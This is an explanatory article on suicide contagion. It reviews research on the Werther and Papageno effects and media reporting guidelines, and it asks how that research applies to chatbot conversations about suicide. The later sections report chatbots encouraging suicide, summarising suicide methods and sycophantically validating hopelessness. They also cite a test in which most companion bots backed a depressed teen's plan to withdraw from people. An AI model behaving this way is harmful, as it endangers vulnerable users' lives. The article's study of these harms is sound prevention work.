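# The Werther effect, suicide contagion and chatbot conversations about suicide

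## The Werther effect: what it means and how strong the evidence is

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after the media publicise a suicide, which researchers attribute to imitation. The American sociologist David Phillips named it in 1974. Later researchers proposed a counterpart, the Papageno effect, in which stories of people who cope with a suicidal crisis reduce suicides. Both ideas came from research on mass media, chiefly newspapers, television and film. Whether they apply to private conversations with an AI chatbot is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on how strong the evidence for the original finding is. Suicide is preventable, and people having suicidal thoughts can get confidential help at any hour by calling 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

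The Werther effect is named after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero takes his own life. Rumours soon spread across Europe that readers were copying him. *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (Phillips, 1974) recounts that nobody ever confirmed these rumours, but authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen still banned the book.

Suicide contagion is the broadest of several related terms. It means the spread of suicidal behaviour from one person to others, whether through personal acquaintance or through media. Imitation, in which one person copies what another did, is a possible explanation of contagion. The Werther effect refers only to contagion through publicity. A suicide cluster is a greater number of suicides close together in time, or in time and place, than chance would produce. A town can have a cluster because a common hardship struck many of its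 people at once, even if nobody copied anyone else. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) warn in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* that clusters "are not equivalent to contagion".

Research on contagion between people who know each other shows how hard it is to separate copying from other causes. Gavan and colleagues (2026) pooled 65 publications with just over a million participants. According to the National Elf Service's *Can You 'Catch' Suicide?*, they found that people exposed to suicidal thoughts or behaviour among friends and peers had 2.77 times the odds of being suicidal themselves, but no higher risk of dying by suicide. The link with suicidal thoughts may not come from copying, since people at risk may choose friends who resemble them. *Mortality Risk Following a Household Suicide*, a large cohort study published in November 2025, found that people who had lost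 a household member to suicide had more than four times the usual risk of suicide and a 23% higher risk of death from natural causes. Copying cannot explain the additional natural deaths, so grief and shared hardship probably explain some of the additional suicides.

### What Phillips counted

Émile Durkheim, whose *Suicide* (1897) shaped the sociology of the subject, accepted that one suicide might influence a few people nearby. He thought this influence was too small to show up in national figures and only hastened deaths that would have happened soon anyway. Few sociologists studied the question until Phillips tested it.

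Phillips listed the suicides that reached the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967, 35 stories in all, and looked at the national count of suicides in the month of each story. If the story ran after the 23rd, he used the following month. To estimate how many suicides the month would have had without the story, he took the mean of the same month in the year before and the year after:

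expected = (same month, year before + same month, year after) / 2

Using the same calendar month removes seasonal effects, and averaging the years on either side removes any steady trend. For example, Marilyn Monroe's death made the front page on 6 August 1962, and the United States recorded 1,838 suicides that month. Two other front-page suicides fell in August 1963, so under Phillips's rule the second control month was August 1964 instead. The mean of the two controls was 1,640.5, which gives an excess of 197.5 suicides, or 12%.

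He made 33 such comparisons (some deaths fell in the same month), and suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of 26 or more rises would be .00066. The typical rise was small, however. Across all 33 comparisons, the total excess was about 1,300 suicides, or 2.6% of the number expected.

Phillips then checked whether suicides rose more after deaths that got more publicity. He sorted the deaths by how many days each was on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, which was the country's most popular daily.

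| Days on the *Daily News* front page | Deaths in the group | Average rise in US suicides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 25.3 |
| 1 | 12 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 35.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 197.5 |

Five groups would fall into exactly this order by chance once in 120 times. A comparison between countries supported the same conclusion. In 16 of the comparisons from 1956 onwards, the London *Daily Mirror* had left the story off its front page. Suicides in England and Wales then ran roughly 3% below expectation, while American suicides mostly rose. The *Mirror* did put the deaths of Monroe and Stephen Ward, the osteopath caught up in the Profumo scandal of 1963, on its front page, and suicides in England and Wales then rose by 10% and 17% respectively.

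Phillips considered three other explanations for the rise in suicides and found no evidence for any of them. If public grief had caused it, the deaths of presidents, who were better known and more admired than most people on his list, should have had at least as large an effect. But suicides rose after five presidential deaths and fell after three, which is about what chance would give. If some earlier change in society had caused both the famous suicide and the others, the story should have appeared in the middle of a wave, but Phillips found no excess in the month before. If coroners who had read the story had become readier to record doubtful deaths as suicides, the counts of accidents and homicides should have fallen. Phillips reported no sign of this, though he left the details for a later paper. He also found no dip in the months after each rise, which suggests that publicity had not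 merely brought deaths forward by a few weeks. He conceded that it might have brought them forward by longer.

### How far the inference holds

The presidential test is weak because eight deaths are too few to rule out much. A more serious problem is that Phillips's study is ecological, meaning that it compares whole populations or periods without data on which individuals were exposed. Nobody knows whether any particular person who died in August 1962 had followed the news about Monroe, and the figures don't show which deaths were among the 197 or so above expectation and which were among the other 1,640.

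The monthly counts also vary a lot on their own. After one front-page story, suicides were 138.5 below the expected number, and after another they were 100 below. Only the rises after Monroe's and Ward's deaths were larger than the largest fall, and together they account for more than a quarter of the total excess. The pattern in the *Daily News* figures depends on the same two people, since the last row is Monroe alone and Ward is one of the two in the row above. The British figures are just as variable, with suicides rising 12% after one story that the *Mirror* had kept off its front page and falling 13% after another.

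Five of the expected figures appear twice, because in each case two deaths in neighbouring years were compared with the same pair of control months. If those months happened to be low, both deaths would seem to have raised the suicide count. Nine of the ten comparisons involved showed rises. The probability of .00066 assumes 33 independent comparisons, so it overstates the evidence, though it is hard to say by how much.

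None of this eliminates the result, but it does suggest that the most famous deaths accounted for much of it. The next important study supported that idea. In 1984 the sociologist Ira Wasserman extended the list of front-page suicides to 1977 and separated celebrities from everyone else. He found that the national suicide rate rose significantly in the month after celebrity suicides, but not after the others. Wasserman concluded that the public imitates more selectively than Phillips had supposed.

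### Television and teenagers

Monthly totals cannot show whether a rise in suicides began before or after a story, so Bollen and Phillips used daily counts in *Imitative Suicides* (1982). They found that American suicides rose after heavily publicised suicide stories on the evening television news, not before them, and that the effect probably lasted no more than 10 days.

Two papers in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* then studied teenagers. Phillips and Lundie Carstensen, in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), examined 38 national news or feature stories from 1973 to 1979 and counted 1,666 teenage suicides in the week after them, against 1,555 expected. Teenage suicides rose by about 7% and adult suicides by less than 0.5%. General features about suicide were followed by as large a rise as reports of a particular death,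 which is odd if imitation explains the effect. Madelyn Gould and David Shaffer, in *The impact of suicide in television movies. Evidence of imitation* (1986), studied four fictional films televised in the New York area. Suicide attempts by teenagers averaged 14 in the two weeks before a broadcast and 22 in the two weeks after, and suicide deaths exceeded the predicted number after three of the four films.

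New studies soon challenged both results. *Fictional depiction of suicide in television films and imitation effects* (Alan Berman, 1988) used national data and found no overall increase in suicides after three films. That same year, Ronald Kessler and colleagues reconsidered the news study in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides*, extending the series to 1984. Over the full 12 years the association disappeared. Teenage suicides had risen after newscasts up to 1980 but fell after them from 1981. *Network television news stories about suicide* (Kessler, Downey and Stipp, 1989) used fuller records of what the networks had shown and found the same reversal among teenagers, with no reliable link among adults in any period. Coverage may have changed around 1980, or the first result may have been partly chance. Either way, it would be rash to assume that the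 7% figure holds for other periods.

A later study by Gould and colleagues gives some support to the idea that coverage matters for young people. It matched each American community that had a cluster of suicides among people aged 13 to 20 between 1988 and 1996 with communities where a suicide had not led to a cluster. Newspapers in the cluster communities had run more stories after the first death, and more detailed ones, as HealthDay's *Media Coverage of Suicide, Teen Suicide Clusters Linked* (2014) reported. Comparing places avoids some of the problems of comparing months, but a community already in difficulty might attract more coverage.

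### The pooled estimate

The best single summary is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, published in the *BMJ* in 2020 by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues. They searched the literature up to September 2019 for studies that compared deaths by suicide before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. They found 31 usable studies. None had a low risk of bias, and the main analyses included the 20 with a moderate risk.

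After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population were 13% higher (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%; 14 studies, typically covering 28 days). Where reports had described the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%; 11 studies). The 30% applies only to deaths by that method, not to all suicides. For suicide reporting in general, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change in suicides, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (5 studies). Those five studies combined harmful, harmless and possibly helpful articles, and none graded the reports by quality.

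The 13% estimate is probably somewhat high. Three of the 14 celebrity studies concerned one man, the actor Robin Williams, and when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only one of the three, the estimate dropped to 10%. They also saw signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, with larger rises after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than of other celebrities (8%). No single figure fits every death, since a provincial politician and a film star will not affect the public equally. It seems fair to estimate that suicides rise by around 10% in the month or so after a famous person's death, and by more for the most famous.

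### After Robin Williams's death

Robin Williams died in August 2014, and his case allows a comparison between countries. In *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) fitted a statistical model to monthly US suicides from 1999 to July 2014 and projected it forward. The model predicted 16,849 suicides from August to December, but there were 18,690, which is 1,841 (10.9%) more. (The paper gives 9.85% because it divides the excess by the observed number.) Deaths by the method that news reports had described rose 32%, while deaths by all other methods combined rose 3%. The same model had accurately forecast suicides for the corresponding months of 2013. Phillips's averaging method would have found a smaller excess for August 2014, because suicides were also high in August 2015, one of the two months it would use as controls.

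If suicides were still high a year later, something slower than imitation of one death may have been involved, and Fink and colleagues say they cannot be certain of the cause. Shaman and colleagues offer a way to reconcile a long excess of suicides with a brief rise in contagion. They fitted a model of the kind used for infectious diseases to suicide deaths and to calls to what is now the 988 Lifeline, which they used as a proxy for suicidal ideation (thinking about or planning suicide without an attempt). In their estimates, the rates of contagion jumped after Williams's death and returned to normal within two weeks, while the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed raised for longer. But their model assumes that contagion exists and accounts for 10% of suicides in ordinary times, so it can estimate the size and timing of contagion on that assumption but cannot test whether contagion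 occurred.

Researchers in Canada and Australia also found rises of about 10%. But Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, used the same kind of model and found 2,051 suicides from August to December 2014 against 1,949 expected, an excess of 5% that was not statistically significant. They speculate that Williams may have been less popular there, as *Mrs Doubtfire* took $0.55 per head in the UK and $0.84 in the United States and Canada. They also suggest that British reporting may have been more restrained, though other journalists criticised it sharply at the time. The counts were about a ninth the size of the American ones, so the study could easily have missed a modest real increase. It is therefore weak evidence that there was no increase, but better evidence that worldwide coverage does not automatically lead to a 10% rise.

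### How publicity might act

Researchers usually propose three mechanisms. One is identification, which means seeing oneself as similar to the person in a story or looking up to that person. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* suggests that a reader at risk who recognises their own struggles in a celebrity's may conclude that suicide is an acceptable response to them. The larger rises in suicides after entertainers' deaths fit this explanation. The age pattern after Williams's death fits it less well, because he was 63 and the steepest American increase was among people aged 30 to 44.

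Normalisation is the idea that frequent coverage makes suicide seem an ordinary response to difficulty. This is plausible, but if the volume of coverage alone were enough, general reporting on suicide should have some effect, and the pooled studies have not detected one.

The third mechanism is that detailed reports bring a method more readily to mind. It has the most specific support, from the 30% pooled rise and the American figures for 2014. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues point out that total suicides rose as well, so people switching methods cannot explain all of the rise. They also cite studies of individuals, in which media stories worsened mood and increased suicidal thoughts, especially among people who had considered suicide before. The researchers in those studies knew who had seen the stories, but they mostly measured thoughts, so the evidence linking the stories to deaths still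 comes from population counts.

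## The Papageno effect and the rules for reporting suicide

In 1974, Phillips drew a second prediction from his theory. If people in difficulty copy responses they see publicised, publicising alternatives to suicide should lower the number of suicides. This was harder to test than the original claim because newspapers seldom gave much space to people who had considered suicide and gone on living.

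The review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* recounts an early study in which Jerome Motto found fewer suicides among young women in Detroit during a 286-day newspaper blackout. A study in Edinburgh came closer to Phillips's prediction. After an 11-part series about a suicidal person whom the Samaritans had helped, suicide attempts did not rise, and more people contacted the service.

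In 2010 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues in Vienna named the predicted fall the Papageno effect, after the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. Papageno becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost his beloved Papagena, but three boys remind him that he has other options, and he lives.

### The Austrian newspaper study

Niederkrotenthaler's group collected every article that mentioned suicide in Austria's 11 largest national newspapers between January and June 2005. After they removed metaphorical uses, passing mentions and other irrelevant items, 497 articles remained. They then made a checklist from the recommendations in 15 sets of reporting guidelines from around the world. For each article, coders recorded whether it named the person, blamed a single cause, quoted an expert, printed a helpline number and so on. Coders working independently agreed on more than 90% of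 their decisions.

Each article also received a score for what happened to suicides after it appeared. The researchers looked only at the newspaper's main market, meaning the regions where the article reached more than 10% of the population, and compared two weeks:

change = suicide rate on days 0 to 6 − suicide rate on days −14 to −8

Day 0 is the day of publication. The analysis excluded the week just before it because television or the internet might already have reported the story.

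A focus on someone who had thought about suicide but not attempted it was the individual feature most clearly linked with a fall in suicides (a correlation of −0.15, from 26 articles). The researchers also used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups articles by the features they tend to share, and found four types. The correlations below compare each type with all the other articles.

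| Type of article | Share of articles | Average change in weekly suicides per 100,000 | Correlation with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide case | 72% | +0.03 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Mastery of crisis | 9% | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Epidemiological facts | 12% | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Expert opinion | 8% | +0.13 | +0.10 |

The "mastery of crisis" articles, about people who coped with a crisis without turning to suicide, are the basis for the Papageno effect. They were the only type of article after which suicides fell on average, by about one per week in a population of 1.25 million.

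The other results in the table are harder to reconcile with the reporting guidelines. Expert-opinion articles had more of the recommended features than any other type, nearly four each on average. They debunked myths, described prevention programmes and gave contact details for support services, but suicides rose after they were published. Printing a support service's contact details was not associated with lower suicide rates. The raw correlation was slightly positive (+0.10), but it was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for other features of the article, the newspaper and the month. Ordinary reports of a suicide made up most of the coverage, and the change in suicides after them was no worse than average.

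The researchers' explanation is that newspapers tended to put experts and statistics into alarming articles, such as those announcing that the social problems behind suicide were getting worse. That may be right, but newspapers may also be more likely to call an expert when suicides are already a local concern. It would be a mistake to conclude that helpline numbers cause suicides, and the conclusion that coping stories prevent them needs the same caution.

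There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. A correlation of −0.11 accounts for just over 1% of the variation in the scores. The researchers also tested about 45 features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so they could expect about two significant results by chance. They got 11, which suggests that some are real. The result for articles about suicidal ideation (p = .001) would remain significant, or nearly so, after a correction for 45 tests. The result for the mastery type (p = .014) would narrowly miss significance even after a correction for only the four types.

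The articles were also not independent. Two articles in the same edition of a newspaper received the same score, and articles published a few days apart shared many of the same deaths. The researchers checked for dependence and found no sign of it, but 490 scored articles still contain much less information than 490 separate experiments would. Finally, the study was ecological and had the same weakness as Phillips's.

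Suicide rates changed more, in either direction, in regions where an article circulated widely (0.22 per 100,000) than in the rest of Austria (0.09). This difference probably doesn't reflect a dose-response relationship, because each of those regions had a smaller population than the rest of Austria, and weekly rates vary more by chance in smaller populations.

Later population studies are consistent with the 2010 result. *Is the narrative the message?* modelled suicides after different kinds of media report and found a decline after coping stories, a rise after harmful ones and little change after reports that were neither. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists, cites a study of a song by the American rapper Logic whose title was the number of the national suicide helpline. Over the 34 days when the song attracted most attention, the helpline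 received over 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides (5.5%). The song more plausibly explains the extra calls than the fall in deaths, which could have had other causes.

### Randomised trials

Trials avoid the ecological problem because researchers randomly choose who sees a coping story and then question the same people. But suicide is too rare for a trial of a few hundred people to detect an effect on deaths, so the trials measure suicidal ideation or willingness to seek help.

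*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled individual data from eight trials, six in Austria and two in Australia, with 2,350 adult participants in total. Some participants read a newspaper interview of about 500 words with someone who had got through a crisis. Others watched a short video, and in one trial men watched a three-hour television documentary. The control groups saw material in a similar format but unrelated to suicide, such as an article about residents annoyed by a building project.

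The main analysis covered 569 people with some vulnerability to suicide, from six of the trials. Suicidal ideation was 0.22 standard deviations lower (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39) among those who had seen a coping story. This is a small effect. The average person in the story group had less suicidal ideation than about 59% of the control group. When the researchers included everyone in those six trials, vulnerable or not, the difference shrank to 0.06 and was not distinguishable from zero. They found no clear effect on help-seeking (0.14, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.43).

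So the evidence for a benefit depends on the vulnerable group. Four of the eight trials counted people as vulnerable if they scored above the median for that trial's own volunteers, which need not be a high score. The researchers had also registered a plan to report results by level of vulnerability, and only later made the vulnerable group their main analysis. They disclosed the change and explained, sensibly, that prevention most needs to reach these people, but the change makes the result somewhat less secure. Five trials measured ideation indirectly, by asking about people's reasons for living and their belief that they could cope. Half of the eight took the final measurement immediately after the story, and none followed people for longer than four weeks.

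Four of the eight trials found no statistically significant change in suicidal ideation, so the World Health Organization overstates the evidence when it describes all eight as having identified protective effects. The pooled analysis is somewhat reassuring about safety, because vulnerable participants did not get worse on average.

That average may not hold for people who are seriously ill. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) reported a trial that came too late for the pooled analysis. They recruited 172 patients in two Vienna hospitals, nearly all of them inpatients, and excluded anyone at imminent risk. About half read an interview with a person who had come close to attempting suicide, called a crisis line and recovered with a counsellor's help. The others read about a campaign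 to rebuild a railway track. Both articles included a short notice about the crisis line.

Among the 99 patients with affective disorders, such as depression, those who read the interview had slightly less suicidal ideation a week later than those who read the other article (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations). Among the 73 patients with other diagnoses, those who read the interview had slightly more ideation immediately afterwards than those who did not (0.19). Mood across the whole interview group worsened immediately after reading, though not a week later, and patients were briefly more willing to call a crisis line. The researchers couldn't identify which diagnoses accounted for the increase in ideation, because most of the diagnostic groups were too small. The results suggest that the same recovery story can help some patients and unsettle others, but with so few patients, the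 difference by diagnosis needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Most of this research tested articles and videos on adults. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomised 299 people aged 14 to 19 to watch either a video about an adolescent who got help for suicidal thoughts or an unrelated one. The World Health Organization lists the trial among those with protective effects. Florian Arendt and colleagues tested social media posts in *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025). They modelled the posts on the Instagram account of Kevin Hines, who survived a suicide attempt and now campaigns for prevention, and showed them to some of their 354 participants, while the rest saw similar-looking posts on other subjects. According to MedUni Vienna's *Social media posts can reduce suicidal thoughts*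 (2025), suicidal ideation fell and willingness to seek help rose, especially among people who began with more ideation. This fits the pattern in the pooled analysis, but it comes from the same circle of researchers. Arendt, Till and Niederkrotenthaler wrote or co-wrote many of the earlier trials, so independent replications would be valuable.

*Mental Health Coping Stories on Social Media* (Yuan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) is an observational study of Twitter users. It compared the posts of 2,468 users in the two weeks before and after they replied to somebody's story of coping with suicidal thoughts with the posts of similar users who had not replied to such a story. The wording of the repliers' posts showed less stress and depression afterwards. However, people who choose to reply to a hopeful story may already be feeling better, and matching the two groups on their earlier posts and behaviour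 cannot fully remove that difference. The study also measured only how people wrote, which is at best an indirect sign of whether they were suicidal.

### What the guidelines tell journalists

The World Health Organization first issued guidelines for journalists in 2000. It produced the fourth and current edition with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) in 2023. IASP's *Suicide The Media Outreach Brief* (2026) still directs journalists to it.

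The guidelines advise journalists to say where people can get help, give accurate facts about suicide and report stories of people who coped. Journalists should take particular care when reporting celebrity deaths and when interviewing bereaved people, and should be aware that the work may affect them too. The guidelines advise against making a suicide the top story or repeating the story unnecessarily. Reports should leave out the method, the location and the contents of any note, and should avoid photographs, video and links to social media. They should also avoid sensational headlines, language that romanticises or normalises suicide, and explanations that reduce a death to a single cause. Journalists should list only a few support services, because a long list can overwhelm a reader, and should avoid presenting survivors as heroes, because recovery may then seem out of reach.

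The evidence is strongest for leaving out the method and taking care when reporting celebrity suicides, since the 2020 meta-analysis found clear rises in suicides associated with reporting the method and with coverage of celebrity suicides. The advice against repetition has weaker support from the Austrian newspaper study, where suicides rose more after repeated stories. Trials of coping stories support a small and probably short-lived effect on suicidal ideation in some people.

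Other rules rest more on judgement. The Austrian study detected no link between suicide rates and whether an article named the person, printed a photograph, gave the location, quoted a note or blamed a single cause. Only 24 articles quoted a note, so the study could easily have missed a real harm. Accuracy and the family's feelings are also reasons to follow these rules, regardless of any effect on imitation. The Austrian correlation and the Logic song give mixed evidence for helpline numbers, but it is hard to object to telling a person in crisis where to find help.

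### Vienna and Canada

Vienna is the best-known example of reporting guidelines in practice. Newspapers there had sensationalized suicides in one public setting, and in 1987 suicide-prevention experts issued guidelines on how to cover them. Sensational coverage declined. According to the World Health Organization, suicides in that setting then fell by 75% and the city's overall suicide rate by 20%.

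The first figure is impressive, and the link with the coverage is plausible because the fall occurred in the setting that newspapers had been writing about. The guidelines are much less likely to have caused the whole of the second fall, which was 20%. If one major celebrity death a year raised suicides by 10% for a month, preventing that rise entirely would lower the yearly total by less than 1%. Local coverage in Vienna may have been unusually harmful, but the fall probably had other causes as well. A later study of Austria as a whole provides a better comparison because it looked at differences between regions. Suicides fell most where newspapers cooperated most closely with the people who wrote the guidelines, though those regions may have differed in other ways.

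The results in Canada were less encouraging. *Changes in Suicide Reporting Quality and Deaths in Ontario* compared 988 articles from before and after the Canadian Psychiatric Association published guidelines in 2009. Ten potentially harmful features became less common, including descriptions of the method and simplistic explanations, and messages of hope became four times as common. The number of suicides in Ontario did not change. The researchers suggest this may be because the association promoted its guidelines only modestly, but that is at best a partial explanation, since reporting did improve. An effect of around 1% on the number of suicides would also have been very hard to detect.

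From 2015 Canadian experts took a more active approach, holding forums and regular discussions with journalists, and Israel ran a national programme at about the same time. Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting*, found that most aspects of coverage improved in both countries. But mentions of the method, the item with the best evidence, became less common only in Canada, where they fell from 40% of articles in 2012 to 22% in 2016–2019. In Israel the share was 63% before and 66% after. The 2012 figures come from only 30 articles per country, and the study compared Israeli tabloids with Canadian broadsheets.

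*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 before-and-after studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, articles were 1.33 times as likely as before to leave out the method and 1.56 times as likely to include accurate educational information. Only three of the studies, one Austrian and two Canadian, counted suicides, which Scotti Requena and colleagues concluded was too few to show whether guidelines reduce deaths.

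## Whether the two effects carry over to a chatbot conversation

The argument for applying the media research to chatbots relies on four premises that are reasonably safe for newspapers but less safe for chatbots. It holds that stories about suicide seem to raise or lower the number of suicides depending on what they contain. Since chatbots now write a great deal about suicide to people who are considering it, the argument concludes that their replies should have the same effects.

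Few commentators discuss chatbots in terms of the Werther or Papageno effect. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, uses the term Werther effect when discussing chatbots. In Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside makes what amounts to a Papageno argument without using the term. IASP's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026) mentions "imitative behaviour", but about social media, where people still publish to an audience.

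### Four premises

Both effects depend on a person to imitate, but in most conversations with a chatbot about suicide, the only suicidal person is the user. Voinea and colleagues offer a possible answer. They argue that users treat a chatbot as a fictional character in a game of make-believe, and Werther was a fictional character too. But Werther's supposed imitators are only a rumour. He also dies in the book, whereas a chatbot companion doesn't usually die in the conversation, so a user who identifies with it has no suicide to copy. There is one to copy when a role-play includes a character's suicide, or when the user brings up a real person's. A Papageno effect requires an example of someone who coped, which a chatbot can provide only by retelling somebody's story or inventing one.

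**Many people see the same story at a known time.** Chatbot conversations differ from one another and happen at all hours. This is mainly a problem for researchers, because a story can affect one reader whether or not a million others have read it, unless it works by making suicide seem normal. Chatbot conversations also have more in common than they seem to, because millions of people use the same few models. When a company changes how a model replies, many conversations change on the same day.

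The content of a newspaper story about suicide only roughly determines whether it helps or harms readers, since the same recovery story seemed to help some psychiatric patients in Vienna and unsettle others. In a chatbot conversation, the user also writes much of the content. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. The same reply could therefore steady one person but not the other.

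*Helping or Hurting?* (2018), a study of online communities, noted that most research on the Werther effect concerns passive exposure across large populations. Voinea and colleagues contrast a novel, which has a fixed text and natural stopping points, with a chatbot, which adapts to the user and is available at any hour. These features could make harmful messages more powerful, but also helpful ones.

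Private conversation about suicide is also a standard part of prevention. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite research showing that asking patients about suicide does not induce suicidal ideation and may reduce it. Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, cite a finding that talking to young people about suicide does not increase the risk of attempts. *Media guidelines*, advice for journalists from Canada's crisis line, 988.ca, attributes "suicide exposure effects" to the wide sharing of excessive detail about a death and says open conversation does not cause them.

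A chatbot is unlikely to give someone the idea of suicide merely by asking about it, but that doesn't make the rest of the conversation safe. In a clinic, the person who asks has training and can act on the answer.

### Harm without imitation

The Werther effect is therefore a poor fit for an ordinary conversation about the user's own suicidal thoughts. Chatbots could still do harm in ways that don't involve imitation.

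The most direct way a chatbot can do harm is by encouraging suicide, in a reply that approves of it or urges it. A chatbot can also supply information about methods. A user called Amelia told Euronews (2025) that she had never researched suicide methods because the information felt inaccessible, until a chatbot on her phone could summarise it immediately. Supplying this information is the closest match to the media research, in which deaths by a particular method rose after reports described it. The rule against describing methods therefore carries over to chatbots better than any other.

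Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, trace it to training that rewards the replies people prefer. They cite research in which a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were right. That research concerned quarrels with other people, so applying it to suicidal thinking is an inference, though a reasonable one. A chatbot should not agree with someone who writes that their situation is hopeless.

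Emotional dependence on a chatbot could isolate a user from people who would notice that something was wrong. Nagata and colleagues describe a test in which 90% of companion and emotional-support chatbots backed a depressed teenager's plan to withdraw from other people. But they also describe a study of Chinese adolescents over time in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. The link between heavy use and distress is probably at least partly because distressed people seek out chatbots.

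One bad conversation could involve all of these problems, but they need different remedies. Blocking information about methods does not reduce dependence, and making a chatbot less agreeable will not stop it from answering a factual question.

### When a user mentions a celebrity's suicide

The media research applies most directly when a distressed user writes that a singer they loved has died by suicide and that they can't stop thinking about it. The user has already seen news of the death and may identify with the singer, and many other people will bring up the same death with the same chatbot that week.

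A chatbot might present the death as an escape from pain and tell the user that their reaction makes sense. This reply breaks the guidelines' rules against romanticising suicide and reducing a death to a single cause, and it offers no help, though it might sound sympathetic. Whiteside wants chatbots to have "hard stops" on such romanticising language.

A better reply acknowledges that the news is upsetting and asks directly whether the user is having thoughts of suicide. It briefly describes how a real person got through such thoughts, gives one crisis line and asks who the user could talk to today. It leaves out how the singer died and does not guess why. Orygen's *Celebrities and other public figures*, a guide to posting about such deaths, warns against sharing speculation before an official source has confirmed a suicide. The warning also applies to a chatbot, because it may have no reliable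 information about a death in the past few days.

The second reply is clearly better by the reporting guidelines, but the expected benefit is modest. In trials, coping stories chosen by researchers, rather than picked or made up by a chatbot, slightly reduced suicidal ideation among vulnerable adults.

The guidelines also leave out much of what matters in a chatbot conversation, because a journalist can't see the reader or ask a question. Whiteside would match the reply to the urgency. For someone who may act today, she would have the chatbot offer to connect them to a crisis line and help them through the next ten minutes, and leave any coping story for later.

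### Why suicide counts would miss an effect

The pooled estimate from the media studies is a 13% rise in suicides after a celebrity's death. In a country with 4,000 suicides a month, that would mean 520 more deaths in a month that researchers already know to check. If suicides happened independently of one another, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 77 deaths in Phillips's comparison with the neighbouring years. Real counts vary more than that, but an increase of 520 would still stand out.

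Suppose chatbots also caused 520 deaths, but spread over a year of continuous use. That would be about 43 a month, too few to distinguish from chance variation, and there would be no particular date after which to look for an increase.

A much larger effect could also escape, because Phillips's method removes any steady trend. Suppose chatbots caused 100 additional suicides a month in one year, 200 a month in the next and 300 a month in the third, as more people used them. For any month in the middle year, the calculation would be:

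expected = (4,100 + 4,300) / 2 = 4,200

The observed number would also be 4,200, so the method would find no excess, despite 7,200 additional deaths over the three years. It would also miss a steadily growing benefit. These numbers are invented and are not evidence about whether chatbots cause or prevent deaths. But because the method can miss such changes, an unremarkable national suicide count is weak evidence that chatbots are harmless.

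Sudden changes to chatbots, such as the withdrawal of a model or a new age limit, might help because they would give researchers the date they lack. With an age limit, researchers could compare 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it, before and after the change. But national suicide counts would still be too coarse to detect the effect. If a chatbot's users accounted for 200 of the 4,000 monthly suicides and the change altered their risk by 13%, the monthly total would differ by 26 deaths.

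Withdrawing a chatbot can also cause distress in itself. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users on a Reddit forum expressed grief, anger and loss, according to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. A rise in suicidal ideation after a withdrawal could therefore mean that the chatbot had been helping, or that people had become dependent on it.

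Data on individuals would be better, and researchers have an advantage over Phillips because chatbot companies have records of who wrote what and when. Maheux et al. (2026) showed that researchers can record young people's chatbot use directly from their devices. Morrin and colleagues propose asking patients to donate their transcripts and linking these, with consent, to health records of self-harm and hospital admissions. They also suggest supervised experiments that compare more and less sycophantic chatbot settings. Most such studies could measure suicidal ideation and self-harm, but deaths would be too rare.

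### How chatbots reply

Most studies so far have examined what chatbots write, not what happens to the people who read it. In March 2023, Campbell and colleagues asked three chatbots for advice about a suicidal friend. All three provided a hotline number, but only Bing Chat mentioned 988. When the researchers repeated the test with more chatbots in 2024, the replies were more comprehensive and put more emphasis on 988. A 2025 study of three leading chatbots found that they handled questions of very low and very high risk well but were inconsistent in between (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*).

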